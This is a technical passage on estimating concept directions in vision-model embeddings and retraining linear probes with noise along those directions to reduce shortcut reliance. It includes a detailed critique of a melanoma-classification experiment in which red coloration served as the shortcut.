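Images with zero activation are plentiful, but they have two drawbacks as a weak group. First, because of the limit of 64, zero activation doesn't guarantee that the concept is absent. A faint red tint may get zero activation in an image with many stronger features. Second, these images may differ from the strong group in many other ways. If a component for ruler marks responds only to close-up photographs, comparing its strong group with all other images gives a direction for close-ups as well as rulers. Images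 with low but positive activation are more like the strong group in other respects, but they are fewer and give a smaller contrast.

The most extreme images have a similar problem. The photographs with the highest redness activation may be red because of a camera fault or an unusual disease, while the probe's errors come from ordinary reddish skin. One can test for this by computing one direction from the top and middle of the ranking and another from the middle and bottom. If a single direction describes the concept well, the two should be nearly parallel. If they aren't, it is safer to use groups from the range of activations the probe will usually encounter.

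Ranking by activation also brings unrelated features into v. The SAE computes the activation from nearly the same vector that becomes the embedding, so some images rank high because an unrelated feature happened to raise the activation. Inspecting the strong group and removing images without the concept can reduce this effect.

The size of the groups determines the random error. If the embeddings in both groups have covariance Σ, the expected squared error of the estimate is

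tr(Σ)/n₊ + tr(Σ)/n₋

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Take an embedding with 768 coordinates, each with variance 1, and a true shift of length 5. With 50 images in each group, the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.67 to the true direction. Increasing the weak group to 5,000 images raises this only to 0.79, because the 50 strong images now cause nearly all of the error. With 500 in each group it is 0.94. Real embeddings concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so these figures are only illustrative, but the smaller group always limits the accuracy.

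Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this random error for several kinds of concept vector. They proved that when the concept examples are fixed and N random images are drawn for comparison, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N. They then computed 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300. The variance fell roughly as predicted in models for images, tables and text, and in two models that combine images and text, one of them CLIP.

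In Wenkmann and Garreau's comparison on tabular data, the difference of means also gave the most stable vector for a given amount of computation. They recommend this estimator, with as many comparison images as the budget allows, for uses that need a stable direction, such as correcting bias. Because they held the concept examples fixed, their 1/N rule covers only the second term of the formula above. When strong images are scarce, adding weak ones soon stops helping.

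### Contamination by the label

A shortcut is by definition more common in one class than in the other, so the strong and weak groups will usually contain different proportions of each class. Let s be the shift that the concept causes and c the shift from class B to class A. Suppose that the classes are equally large and that the concept occurs in 80% of class A and 20% of class B. Then 80% of the images with the concept belong to class A, compared with 20% of the images without it. The difference of means is

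v = s + (0.8 − 0.2)c = s + 0.6c

If s and c are perpendicular and equally long, this estimate is 31° away from the true direction. The imbalance is larger in Waterbirds, where, by the counts given earlier, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background. The difference of means for "water" is therefore about s + 0.84c. Noise along such a direction would also blur the core feature the probe should use.

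A filter trained on the same groups also picks up c, because the class helps to predict the concept, but it can pick up less of it than the difference of means does. In the 80/20 example, suppose s and c have length 1 and the remaining noise has variance 0.1 along each. The covariance within each group then includes the variation between classes, so Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on c, and the filter ends up 13° from s instead of 31°. Noise that is independent of the concept turns the filter away from s but cancels in the difference of means, which is the case that Pahde and colleagues' proof covers. Features correlated with the concept remain in the difference of means, though the filter can reduce their weight.

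The results of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fit this account. They compared concept vectors for the same 148 objects in ResNet50, using several measures that should show whether a vector contains background as well as the object. The table gives their results for 50 images with the object and 50 without.

| Measure | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images (guessing gives 50%) | 82.9% | 80.4% |
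| Accuracy after replacing the background | 55.1% | 53.5% |
| Share of the evidence located on the object itself | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Average overlap with the change caused by a new background (cosine, ignoring sign) | 0.062 | 0.092 |
| Average cosine similarity between vectors for different objects | 0.086 | 0.206 |

The pattern direction did worse on every measure. The two accuracy rows are a harsh test of it because they use the vector as a detector, which is the filter's purpose. The overlap with background changes is more relevant, since a direction that represents only the object should move little when the background changes. The last row suggests that pattern directions for different objects partly represent the same surroundings.

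More data did not fix this. As the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per group, filters became more accurate, but pattern directions hardly improved and became less robust to changes such as a new background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one without grass barely changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its weights to get that picture right. So the 1/N rule applies only to the random error, and a large sample gives a very stable estimate of s + 0.6c.

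The filters were also substantially contaminated, so replacing the difference of means with a filter does not solve the problem. For each object, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that the filter had wrongly flagged as containing it, then trained a second filter using these images as positive examples. Although the second filter had never been given a picture of the object, it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original filter. The average cosine similarity between the two filters was 0.62.

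### Removing the contamination

The simplest remedy is to estimate the direction within one class. Among images of class A, the strong and weak groups both contain the shift c, so it cancels and leaves s. Dreyer and colleagues did this for redness, using only non-melanoma images. When both classes have enough images with and without the concept, one can compute a direction in each class and average the two. If the two directions clearly differ even though the groups are large, either the concept changes the embedding differently in each class or some other feature accompanies the concept in one class.

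Comparing strongly and weakly activating samples within a single class keeps only differences between the labeled classes out of the estimated direction. "Non-melanoma" in ISIC 2019 covers seven diagnoses, and if some are redder than others, other differences between those diagnoses can still enter the redness direction.

Matching each strong image to a weak image with the same class, diagnosis and camera gives these features the same distribution in both groups. Each added feature makes matches harder to find. In Waterbirds, matching on class alone is already difficult because there are few images of waterbirds on land. Weighting the images so that both groups have the same proportions avoids discarding any, but the estimate then depends heavily on the few images in the rarest combination.

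Another option is to estimate the correlated directions together by regressing the embeddings on both the concept and the class. The coefficient of the concept is then its shift with the class held constant. In the 80/20 example, the correlation between concept and class is 0.6, which raises the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.56. The regression therefore needs about 56% more images to be as precise as it would be without the correlation. The regression can also include other labelled concepts, which would help with pairs such as beards and neckties. But it assumes that the shifts add up, so that redness moves a melanoma's embedding in the same way as a harmless mole's.

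A tempting shortcut is to estimate the class direction separately and delete it from v. This can overcorrect, because the concept contaminates the class direction just as the class contaminates the concept direction. In the example, the difference between the class means is u = c + 0.6s. Deleting the part of v = s + 0.6c that lies along u leaves a multiple of s − 0.6c, which is again 31° from s, but on the other side. Solving for both shifts together gives the right answer:

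s = (v − 0.6u) / (1 − 0.6²)

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried the deletion with their false-alarm vectors. For "car", images generated to match the original filter showed roads and vegetation, which were much less prominent after the deletion. The researchers call the approach promising, but their evidence consists of images like these.

None of these remedies works if the concept and the class always occur together, because no images show one without the other. It is still possible to estimate the direction by editing the concept into a set of photographs and averaging the changes in their embeddings, as Pahde and colleagues did to find their true directions. Each photograph is compared with its own edited version, so class, camera and diagnosis cancel exactly. However, the estimate is only as good as the edit, and an artificial red tint may move the embedding differently from naturally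 red skin. If it does, testing the corrected probe with the same edit would be weak evidence of how the probe behaves on real red skin.

### Checking stability by resampling

A direction that changes a lot from one sample to another is unlikely to be accurate. To check this, split the strong group and the weak group into random halves, compute a direction from each pair of halves, and take the cosine similarity r between the two. Each half-sample direction is noisier than the full one, so r understates the quality of the full estimate. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine similarity between the full estimate and the direction that an unlimited sample would give is about

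√(2r / (1 + r))

In the earlier example with 768 coordinates and 50 images per group, r would be about 0.29, corresponding to 0.67. With 500 images per group, r would be 0.80, corresponding to 0.94. Repeating the split many times and averaging r makes the result less dependent on any single split. Shuffling the activations among the images and repeating the procedure shows what values of r to expect by chance.

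Directions estimated from bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement from the same two groups of images, look more alike than independent estimates would, because the samples share whatever is unusual about those images. In the example with 50 images per group, two bootstrap directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.64, compared with 0.45 for two directions from entirely new images. Wenkmann and Garreau also sampled with replacement, but from pools of at least 1,000 examples, which makes the overlap much smaller.

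Computing the probe's sensitivity w · v for each resampled direction is also useful. If its sign changes between resamples, the data are insufficient to tell whether the concept raises or lowers the probe's score for the class. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the variance of this kind of sensitivity also falls as 1/N.

Resampling measures only random error. With large groups, a direction that partly encodes the label would still have an r close to 1, so a high r is reassuring only if directions estimated within different classes also agree.

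## Adding noise along the direction and retraining the probe

Direction noise needs only the training embeddings, their labels and the estimated concept direction. From here on v has length one, so we divide the difference of the group means by its own length. The procedure is:

1. Choose a spread σ, in the same units as the embeddings.
2. For every training embedding x, draw a random number ε with mean zero and standard deviation σ, ignoring both the image and its label.
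3. Replace x with x′ = x + εv and keep the label y.
4. Train a new probe on the pairs (x′, y).
5. At test time, give the new probe ordinary embeddings, without noise.

Dreyer and colleagues wrote the shift slightly differently. They kept the difference of means u at its original length, drew p uniformly between 0 and 1, and set

x′ = x + α(p − 0.5)u

with α = 0.5 in their main experiment. This moves an embedding by at most a quarter of the gap between the strong and weak groups, in either direction. In the notation used here, σ is α‖u‖/√12, or about 0.14‖u‖.

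### Why the noise must be independent of the label

The noise works by making an embedding's position along v a worse predictor of the label. If ε has mean zero in both classes, the gap between the class averages stays the same, while the spread around each average grows. If the position along v originally has standard deviation τ, its correlation with the label falls by a factor of

1/√(1 + σ²/τ²)

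When σ is three times τ, the correlation falls to 32% of its former value. It never reaches zero, so the noise weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it.

Noise that depends on the label changes the gap between the class averages. Suppose the averages differ by 0.6 along the redness direction. Noise with a mean of −0.6 in the redder class and zero in the other would cancel the gap, but a mean of −1.2 in the redder class would reverse it and teach the probe the opposite shortcut. Choosing the right mean requires knowing the size of the gap, which isn't necessary with independent noise.

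The noise must also be independent of the embedding. If we gave reddish images negative shifts and pale images positive ones, we would be removing the concept from the data, as projection does.

### The penalty under squared loss

Let t be the label written as a number, such as +1 or −1, and let s = w · x + c be the probe's score. The noise changes the score to s + ε(w · v). Averaged over ε, the squared error is

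E[(s + ε(w · v) − t)²] = (s − t)² + 2(s − t)(w · v)E[ε] + (w · v)²E[ε²]

The middle term is zero because ε has mean zero and doesn't depend on x or t. The last term is σ²(w · v)². Training on noisy embeddings is therefore the same, on average, as training on the original ones with an added penalty:

squared error + σ²(w · v)²

The penalty grows with the probe's sensitivity to the concept and doesn't depend on any other property of w. It is exact for any σ. Only the variance of the noise matters, so uniform and Gaussian noise with the same σ have the same effect.

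This is a special case of an old result. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that adding a little noise to all the inputs of a neural network has the same effect as penalising the squared slopes of its output. A linear probe's slope is w everywhere, so noise in every direction penalises ‖w‖², as ridge regression does, and noise along v penalises only the slope along v.

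### The penalty under logistic loss

Most probes, including the one that Dreyer and colleagues trained for melanoma, use logistic regression. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty for a family of models that includes it. Write A(s) = log(1 + eˢ). With labels 0 and 1, the logistic loss is A(s) − ts. The noise leaves the average of ts unchanged, so the penalty is the average increase in A:

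E[A(s + ε(w · v))] − A(s) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) σ²(w · v)²

Here p is the predicted probability of class 1. The approximation on the right keeps only the first nonzero term of a Taylor series.

Neither side contains the label. Wager and colleagues point out that this justifies training with noise and then predicting without it. They also estimated such a penalty from unlabelled documents, so unlabelled photographs could in principle be used to estimate the penalty here.

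The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for a prediction of 99%, so the penalty is much smaller for confident predictions. The same factor scales the curvature of each image's loss with respect to the weights, so the balance between the penalty and the data changes less than the penalty alone does.

Wager and colleagues found the approximation generally accurate, but too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. These errors grow with the noise. If Gaussian noise moves the score by a standard deviation of 2, the approximate penalty at p = 0.5 is 0.50 and the true penalty is 0.37. At p = 0.99, the approximate penalty is 0.020 and the true penalty is 0.043. Adding more terms to the series may not help. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) shows that the series does not converge for dropout noise, which sets random features to zero.

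### The closed form for a linear discriminant

A linear discriminant is a classifier whose weights have an explicit formula, so it shows exactly what the noise does. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance of the embeddings within each class. Without noise, the weights are w₀ = Σ⁻¹δ, as for the filter direction. The noise leaves δ unchanged and adds σ²vvᵀ to the covariance, so the new weights are

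w = (Σ + σ²vvᵀ)⁻¹δ

A standard identity for inverting such a sum gives

w = w₀ − [σ²(w₀ · v) / (1 + σ²vᵀΣ⁻¹v)] Σ⁻¹v

Multiplying both sides by v gives the new sensitivity to the concept:

w · v = (w₀ · v) / (1 + σ²vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The sensitivity keeps its sign but shrinks, approaching zero as σ grows. Least squares gives the same weights up to a constant factor. Logistic regression does too if the embeddings in each class follow a normal distribution with the same Σ, the noise is Gaussian, the sample is large and no other penalty applies.

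The correction in the formula is in the direction Σ⁻¹v, so retraining changes the weights on every feature that varies with the concept, rather than just removing the v component of the old weights. For very large σ, the retrained probe is the best linear discriminant among those with w · v = 0.

That restriction can increase the error rate even if the concept isn't a shortcut. The filter described earlier subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. If redness appears in the second coordinate, heavy noise along it prevents this correction, and the error rate rises from 20% back to 31%. A nonzero w · v can therefore reflect either a useful correction or a shortcut.

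The closed form avoids random draws, but it requires estimating Σ, which is hard when embeddings have many dimensions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of language models, computes Σ⁻¹δ within only the 200 directions of greatest variance, out of 2,304 dimensions. This restriction would work with direction noise only if those 200 directions contained most of v.

### An example with one shortcut

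Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. Moving from class B to class A increases the first coordinate (the core feature) by 1, and adding the concept increases the second (the shortcut) by 1. As before, the concept occurs in 80% of class A and 20% of class B, so the class means differ by δ = (1, 0.6). If Σ is the identity matrix, the weights without noise are also (1, 0.6).

Adding noise with σ = 3 along the true concept direction, v = (0, 1), raises the variance of the second coordinate from 1 to 10. The retrained probe's weights are (1, 0.06), so the core weight is unchanged and the shortcut weight is a tenth of what it was.

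A direction contaminated by the class gives a very different result. The difference of means between all images with and without the concept is (0.6, 1), or (0.51, 0.86) at length one. With the same σ, the weights become about (0.52, −0.19). The core weight has halved and the shortcut weight has changed sign, so the probe now treats the concept as evidence for the wrong class. This is consistent with the closed form, because the probe's sensitivity to the contaminated direction has kept its sign.

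The table gives the accuracy of each classifier, assuming classes of equal size and normally distributed noise. "Typical" images are class A images with the concept and class B images without it, and "atypical" images are the rest.

| Training | Weights (core, shortcut) | Typical images | Atypical images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | (1, 0.6) | 76% | 57% | 72% |
| Noise along the true direction | (1, 0.06) | 70% | 68% | 70% |
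| Noise along the contaminated direction | (0.52, −0.19) | 62% | 74% | 64% |

With the true direction, accuracy on atypical images rises by 11 percentage points, while average accuracy falls by only 2. Some fall is unavoidable because the shortcut helps on data in which it is common. With the contaminated direction, typical images become the worst group. Worst-group accuracy still rises from 57% to 62%, so someone looking only at that measure might not notice that the correction went wrong.

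### Choosing σ

The closed form can guide the choice of σ. The quantity 1/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is the variance along v that the other directions cannot linearly predict. Cutting w · v by 90% requires σ to be three times the square root of this unpredictable variance. In the example with correlated coordinates, the unpredictable variance is 0.36, so σ = 1.8 is enough. Real embeddings have hundreds of correlated dimensions, so their unpredictable variance can be much smaller than the total variance along v.

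For the noise that Dreyer and colleagues used, the sensitivity shrinks by

1 / (1 + α²D²/12)

where D is the distance between the strong and weak groups, in within-class standard deviations along the direction that separates them best. With α = 0.5, D has to be 6.9 to halve the sensitivity. If D is 4, the sensitivity falls by only a quarter, and a 90% cut needs an α of about 2.6. By this formula α = 0.5 is a mild setting. Dreyer and colleagues did find that increasing α made the probe more robust to changes in redness.

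Adding more noise can make the probe worse, because the estimated direction is never exact. In the example with the contaminated direction, a σ of about 1.46 gives weights of (0.64, 0), so the probe ignores the shortcut. Increasing σ further makes the shortcut weight negative, and the weights approach (0.47, −0.28). With the true direction, a larger σ only brings the shortcut weight closer to zero.

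Random error in v also limits how much sensitivity to the concept the noise can remove. Suppose Σ is the identity and the error in v is unrelated to the class difference. If the estimate has a cosine similarity of r to the true direction, even unlimited noise removes only a share r² of the sensitivity to the true concept. In the earlier discussion of sample sizes, 50 images per group gave r = 0.67, so 55% of the sensitivity would remain. With 500 images per group, r was 0.94 and 12% would remain. Collecting more images for the estimate can help more than raising σ.

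Retraining a linear probe takes little compute, so one can try a range of values for σ and measure each probe's accuracy on images in which the concept has been edited. Ordinary validation images are poorly suited to choosing σ because they usually share the shortcut and so favour the probe trained without noise. A sensible choice is the smallest σ beyond which accuracy on the edited images stops improving. The final test should use different edits.

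### Fresh noise or fixed copies

One can draw new noise on each pass through the data, or make noisy copies once and train on those. Hagiwara (2022), in *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies*, compared the two for linear regression with noise in every coordinate. Fresh noise acted like a ridge penalty, as expected. Fixed copies had a very similar effect when there were more examples than dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, the model trained on fixed copies overfitted their particular noise values, and the two methods gave different results.

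Hagiwara kept the original data alongside K noisy copies, which multiplies the penalty by K/(K + 1). With one noisy copy per original, the penalty is halved, and doubling σ² restores it. In mini-batch training, the extra copies also act like a learning rate K + 1 times as high, so probes with and without noise should both be trained until they converge before they are compared. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) studied a related model with random features and found that Gaussian noise becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of copies tends to infinity.

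Noise along a single direction behaves better than noise in every coordinate when dimensions outnumber examples. Suppose that a probe trained with squared loss fits both an original and its noisy copy exactly. Then

w · x + c = t and w · x + c + ε(w · v) = t

and subtracting one equation from the other gives w · v = 0. Keeping the original next to even one fixed copy thus prevents the probe from overfitting its way around the noise. Replacing each original with a single noisy version gives no such protection, since the probe can use its spare dimensions to fit whatever values of ε it received.

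Fixed noise can also be correlated with the label by chance. With n images split equally between the classes, the average ε in the two classes will typically differ by about 2σ/√n. For σ = 3 and 100 images this is 0.6, as large as the shortcut's contribution to δ in the example above. With 10,000 images it is 0.06. A simple fix is to use every image twice, once at x + σv and once at x − σv. The noise then has mean zero and variance σ² for every image, which gives the exact penalty under squared loss.

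### Regularised probes and normalised embeddings

Probes usually come with a ridge penalty τ‖w‖², where τ now stands for the strength of the penalty. For least squares it changes the closed form to

w ∝ (Σ + τI + σ²vvᵀ)⁻¹δ

so the noise has to compete with τ as well as with the natural variance. In the two-coordinate example with σ = 3, the shortcut weight is 0.06 times the core weight when τ = 0, but 0.32 times when τ = 9. This follows from the tendency that Holstege and colleagues described, in which a ridge penalty makes weight on high-variance directions cheap. Noise turns v into such a direction.

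Holstege and colleagues address this by whitening the embeddings, which transforms them so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If we whiten after adding the noise, the ridge penalty no longer favours v, and the weights again point in the direction given by the original closed form. We have to apply the same transformation to the clean embeddings at test time. If we instead whiten before adding the noise, we have to transform v too, or estimate it again from the whitened data. Holstege and colleagues warn that whitening can greatly inflate uninformative directions when the covariance matrix is nearly singular, and they adjust the estimated variances to prevent this.

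The closed form fails in another way when a probe can separate the training classes perfectly. As Holstege and colleagues recall, logistic regression with a vanishing ridge penalty then approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest ‖w‖ that still puts every example at least one unit of score on the correct side. If the noise never exceeds r in size, and there are enough noisy copies, this condition becomes

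yᵢ(w · xᵢ + c) ≥ 1 + r|w · v|

with labels of +1 and −1. What matters now is the largest possible shift, not the variance. Uniform noise with a small range may change little, whereas Gaussian noise has no upper limit and pushes w · v towards zero as the copies multiply.

Many pipelines scale CLIP embeddings to length one, which makes a σ like 3 far too large. If a unit-length embedding has 768 coordinates, their variances add up to at most 1, so the average variance is at most 0.0013, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.036. On this scale, even σ = 0.1 is substantial, and a ridge penalty of τ = 0.01 is about eight times the average variance.

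We should add the noise after scaling each embedding to length one. If we rescale after adding it, an embedding perpendicular to v keeps only 1/√(1 + ε²) of its original content, or 71% when ε = 1. Large noise would then make every embedding point nearly along v or against it, blurring the core features as well as the shortcut. The simple penalty would also no longer hold. For shifts of 0.1, the loss of content is only 0.5%, so the order matters mainly when the noise is strong.

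### The origin in Augmentive ClArC

Direction noise derives from Augmentive Class Artifact Compensation, or Augmentive ClArC. Anders, Weber and colleagues introduced this method in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020, first posted in 2019), using a small logistic regression as an example. An artifact in some examples of class A rotated the decision boundary, although the model still classified every example correctly. They took the difference between the averages of class A examples with and without the artifact, added it to some examples of class B, and continued training. The boundary returned almost to where it would have been without the artifact. The shift deliberately depended on the label, to make the artifact equally common in both classes.

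For deep networks, Anders and colleagues used a different shift. They trained an SVM to detect the artifact in the activations of one layer and took its weight vector, a filter direction, as v. They then moved activations along v to z, the average position of the examples with the artifact:

x′ = x + (z − v · x)v

During fine-tuning they applied the shift at random to examples from all classes, and trained only the layers above the chosen one.

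In a test on handwritten digits, they added colour directly to the images. They coloured 20% of the examples of one digit and later coloured the whole test set, on which some of the original networks fell to 10% accuracy. After fine-tuning with coloured examples from every class, accuracy on the coloured test set stayed close to the 99% that the networks reached on the normal one.

They also tested shifts inside a VGG-16 network on 100 ImageNet classes, modifying half of the activations. The correction did not lower accuracy on ordinary images, and it greatly raised accuracy when they added the artifact direction to every validation example. But they added the same vector they had used in training, so the gain shows only that the network had become less sensitive to it. Maps of the relevant pixels suggested that the correction had targeted the right concept for jigsaw patterns, image borders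 and mannequin heads, but not for a coloured pattern on ocarinas, probably because the vector did not represent that pattern well.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues argue in *From Hope to Safety* (2023) that this kind of augmentation may unlearn a shortcut only partially, because it affects the network's sensitivity indirectly. They instead penalise the squared slope along the concept direction. For a linear probe that slope is w · v, so under squared loss their penalty has the same form as the one that direction noise produces. Independent evidence on Augmentive ClArC is scarce. Delzer and Bender describe it in their comparison of correction methods but test only two related methods, the slope penalty and projection.

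A linear probe makes the weakness of a fixed target easy to see. If we move every training embedding to the same position z along v, its score is

(w · x without the v part) + (w · v)z + c

The last two terms are the same for all images, so training can adjust only their sum. Fine-tuning from the old weights can keep most of the old w · v and absorb the change in c. Moving only some of the images doesn't solve this. In the two-coordinate example, moving a random half of them to the artifact's average position lowers the shortcut weight from 0.6 to 0.51, and moving 90% lowers it to 0.46. Using the shortcut still reduces the loss on the images left in place and adds little to the loss on those that were moved. Random shifts work better because they give embeddings with the same label many different positions along v, so any dependence on that position causes errors.

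### What changes when the encoder is frozen

In a deep network, the layers below the shift might learn to encode the artifact along a new direction that the noise doesn't cover, which would undo the correction. Anders and colleagues therefore froze those layers, and Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues did the same for their penalty. A probe on a frozen model doesn't need this extra step, because the embeddings don't change during training and v stays as accurate as it was at the start.

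A linear probe also has the same slope along v, w · v, for every image, and anyone with the weights can check it. In a deep network, the slope can differ from image to image, so fine-tuning may remove the dependence on v for some images and leave it for others.

But a frozen encoder can't learn better features to replace the shortcut. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned the upper layers of a network, which could then build new combinations of features, whereas a probe can only reweight the features already in the embedding. If the embedding represents the shape of a lesion poorly, noise along the redness direction will make the probe less dependent on redness but no better at recognising melanoma.

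The encoder may also have represented the concept in more than one way from the start. For example, a strong tint might move the embedding along a curve that bends away from v. The probe can still use the part of the concept that noise along v doesn't affect, and retraining may even increase the probe's weight on that part.

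## The melanoma experiment: design, results and gaps

Dreyer and colleagues tested direction noise on only one task, telling melanoma from other skin lesions in close-up photographs. They took the photographs from ISIC 2019 and computed the embeddings with WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions.

### The probe and the red direction

The training set contained 3,629 melanoma images (a random 80% of those available) and 4,000 images of other lesions. A logistic regression probe fitted to their embeddings correctly classified 80.5% of the melanomas and 68.1% of the other lesions in the test set. The SAE components for red and pink backgrounds were among the most relevant for the non-melanoma class and contributed on average 4.9% and 2.8% of the probe's output.

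Other studies suggest that this cue is real and not a quirk of the SAE. In hand-made annotations of ISIC 2019, Rane and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between red colour and harmless moles, slightly stronger than the 0.18 between rulers and melanoma. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained a whole network (a ResNet50) on the same archive and found that it recognised some moles by red skin. Both studies share authors with the melanoma experiment. DeGrave and colleagues, who are outside this group, audited five dermatology classifiers and found that they used colour balance and the texture of the background skin.

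To estimate the direction, Dreyer and colleagues used one of the two components, #2703. Its activation has a mean of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.65, so it must be active on at least 76% of images. This makes it more like a general scale of redness than a detector for a rare artifact. The strong group contained non-melanoma images with an activation above 2.5, about two standard deviations above the mean. The weak group contained those with an activation below 1.0, only about a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. If activations were normally distributed, about 2% of images would fall in the strong group and 40% in the weak one. The direction therefore describes how unusually red photographs differ from ordinary and pale ones.

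Even among non-melanoma images, the two groups can differ in more than redness. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) formed high and low groups of skin images by their scores for a blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma. The groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score, but by 1.22 in the score for visible blood vessels. For four other concepts, they paired each high image with a low one that had the same melanoma label and similar scores for the remaining concepts. The matching kept every unwanted difference below 0.16 standard deviations, while the intended differences were above 2. Dreyer and colleagues did no such matching, so their red direction may also represent other features, such as visible blood vessels.

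### Doubling the red channel

To test the probe, Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red value of every pixel in the photographs, up to the maximum, or reduced it by a fifth, and then computed new embeddings. This is a stronger test than adding v to the test embeddings, because the correction never used the edited photographs.

Doubling the red in the photographs lowered the original probe's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, because the probe was treating red as evidence against melanoma.

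The gain on one class offset much of the loss on the other, so the average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the edit moved them towards "non-melanoma" by about half a standard deviation, and the AUC fell only from about 0.83 to 0.80. So the edit acted mostly like a change in the decision threshold. A clinic whose camera made every photograph redder could undo most of the harm by resetting the threshold. That wouldn't work if only some photographs were redder, because no single threshold would suit both kinds.

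### The improvement after adding noise

Dreyer and colleagues then retrained the probe with noise of strength α = 0.5 along the red direction. Doubling the red lowered the new probe's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 ± 2.0 percentage points, about a quarter of the original probe's drop of 20.6 ± 2.1. The difference between the two drops is more than five times its standard error, so chance in the choice of test images cannot plausibly explain it.

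About 900 melanomas were left for testing, and the standard errors are roughly what a sample of that size would give, so they seem to leave out variation between training runs. A different random choice of the 4,000 non-melanoma images, or new random noise, might give a somewhat different improvement. Training each probe ten or twenty times would show how much the improvement varies.

A small fall in accuracy when red is doubled doesn't show that a probe is good, because a probe that called every image melanoma would show no fall at all. How much accuracy the correction loses depends on the new probe's accuracy on unedited photographs, which Dreyer and colleagues plot but do not give as a number. They also plot, without numbers, its accuracy on non-melanoma images and all the results with reduced red. They describe accuracy on both classes as more stable whether red is increased or reduced.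 But cutting red by a fifth is a much milder edit than doubling it, so stability is easier to achieve when red is reduced.

The improvement is also larger than the closed form for a linear discriminant predicts. At this strength, the formula gives a three-quarters cut in sensitivity only if the strong and weak groups are 12 within-class standard deviations apart, but the activation cut-offs suggest a distance of three or four. This is possibly because doubling the red moves embeddings in a somewhat different direction from v, and retraining may have reduced sensitivity to that direction more than sensitivity to v.

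Dreyer and colleagues also leave out training details that could matter, including how strongly they penalised large weights, whether they drew new noise on each pass, and whether they scaled the embeddings to length one. The README for their public code labels the project as under development and lists no script for the melanoma experiment.

### The component that changed sides

Both colour components became less relevant after retraining, although the noise direction came from only one of them. Their effects on the embedding probably overlap. Component #2703 also changed sign, so it counted as evidence for melanoma after retraining.

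Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the component responds to the lesion itself. They cite a medical article on amelanotic melanoma, a form with little or no dark pigment that often looks pink or red. Neither of the groups they used to build the direction contained melanomas, so the noise may not have blurred any redness specific to melanomas, which gives this reading some support.

But they had flagged the component because it responded to a red background. If it responds to both the background and the lesion, a linear probe can't treat the two differently, because its weights fix a single sign for the component's effect on the score. Red skin around a harmless mole would then raise the melanoma score, just as a red lesion would. Pahde and colleagues warn in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that models may mix lesions' colour patterns with natural variation in skin tone, and that suppressing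 a shortcut can damage valid features entangled with it.

The sign change may also be an over-correction. In the ideal case, noise reduces the probe's sensitivity to v without reversing it. However, v is a difference between group averages rather than the component's own vector, so the component's contribution can change sign even when the sensitivity to v does not. The new sign would then be a side effect of the correction and have no medical meaning.

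Doubling the red in the photographs still lowered the probe's accuracy on melanomas, so on balance the edit pushed scores away from melanoma. The probe therefore didn't reverse its response to red as a whole. If the edit raises the activation of #2703, as one would expect, other features must have outweighed its effect.

Two further tests could help decide between the interpretations. Reddening only the lesion, and then only the skin around it, would show which activates #2703. Retraining on resampled images would show whether the new sign is stable or the weight is small and above zero by chance.

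### An edit that also changes the lesion

Doubling the red channel can change the lesion more than the skin, because red values are capped at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a pixel of pale skin has a red value of 0.8 and a pixel of a brown lesion has 0.35, doubling raises the skin by 0.2, to 1.0, and the lesion by 0.35, to 0.7, which turns the brown lesion red.

This matters because melanoma classifiers respond to the pigment in a lesion. Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with a separate control for each of seven features that dermatologists check. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 of the classifiers they had trained on ISIC 2020. The pigmentation control also changed other features, especially the blue-whitish veil, so the rise can't be attributed to pigmentation alone. Still, some of the 20.6-point fall may be a reasonable response to a lesion that no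 longer looks dark. The corrected probe's stability could then mean that it relies less on the lesion's colour, which would be a drawback.

Editing only the background would avoid this problem. *CAMEO* (2026), a method for making skin classifiers more robust, changes the skin around a lesion and leaves the lesion untouched. If the original probe's accuracy fell as much when only the background was tinted red, and the corrected probe's did not, there would be much stronger evidence that the correction fixed a background shortcut.

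The doubled red may also be unrealistic. Rahman and colleagues checked their generated images against the range of average colours that covers 99% of real images. At first, 78.5% to 84.8% of the generated images fell outside that range, and the researchers corrected the generator before using it for the audit. The same check on the reddened photographs would show whether they resemble photographs a clinic would produce.

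### Missing controls

Dreyer and colleagues compare the corrected probe with one trained without noise. They also find that stronger noise gives more stability, which suggests that the noise caused the improvement. But they report no results for a random direction, equal noise in all directions, or projection, so the experiment doesn't show that the red direction was the right one to use or that noise was the best way to use it.

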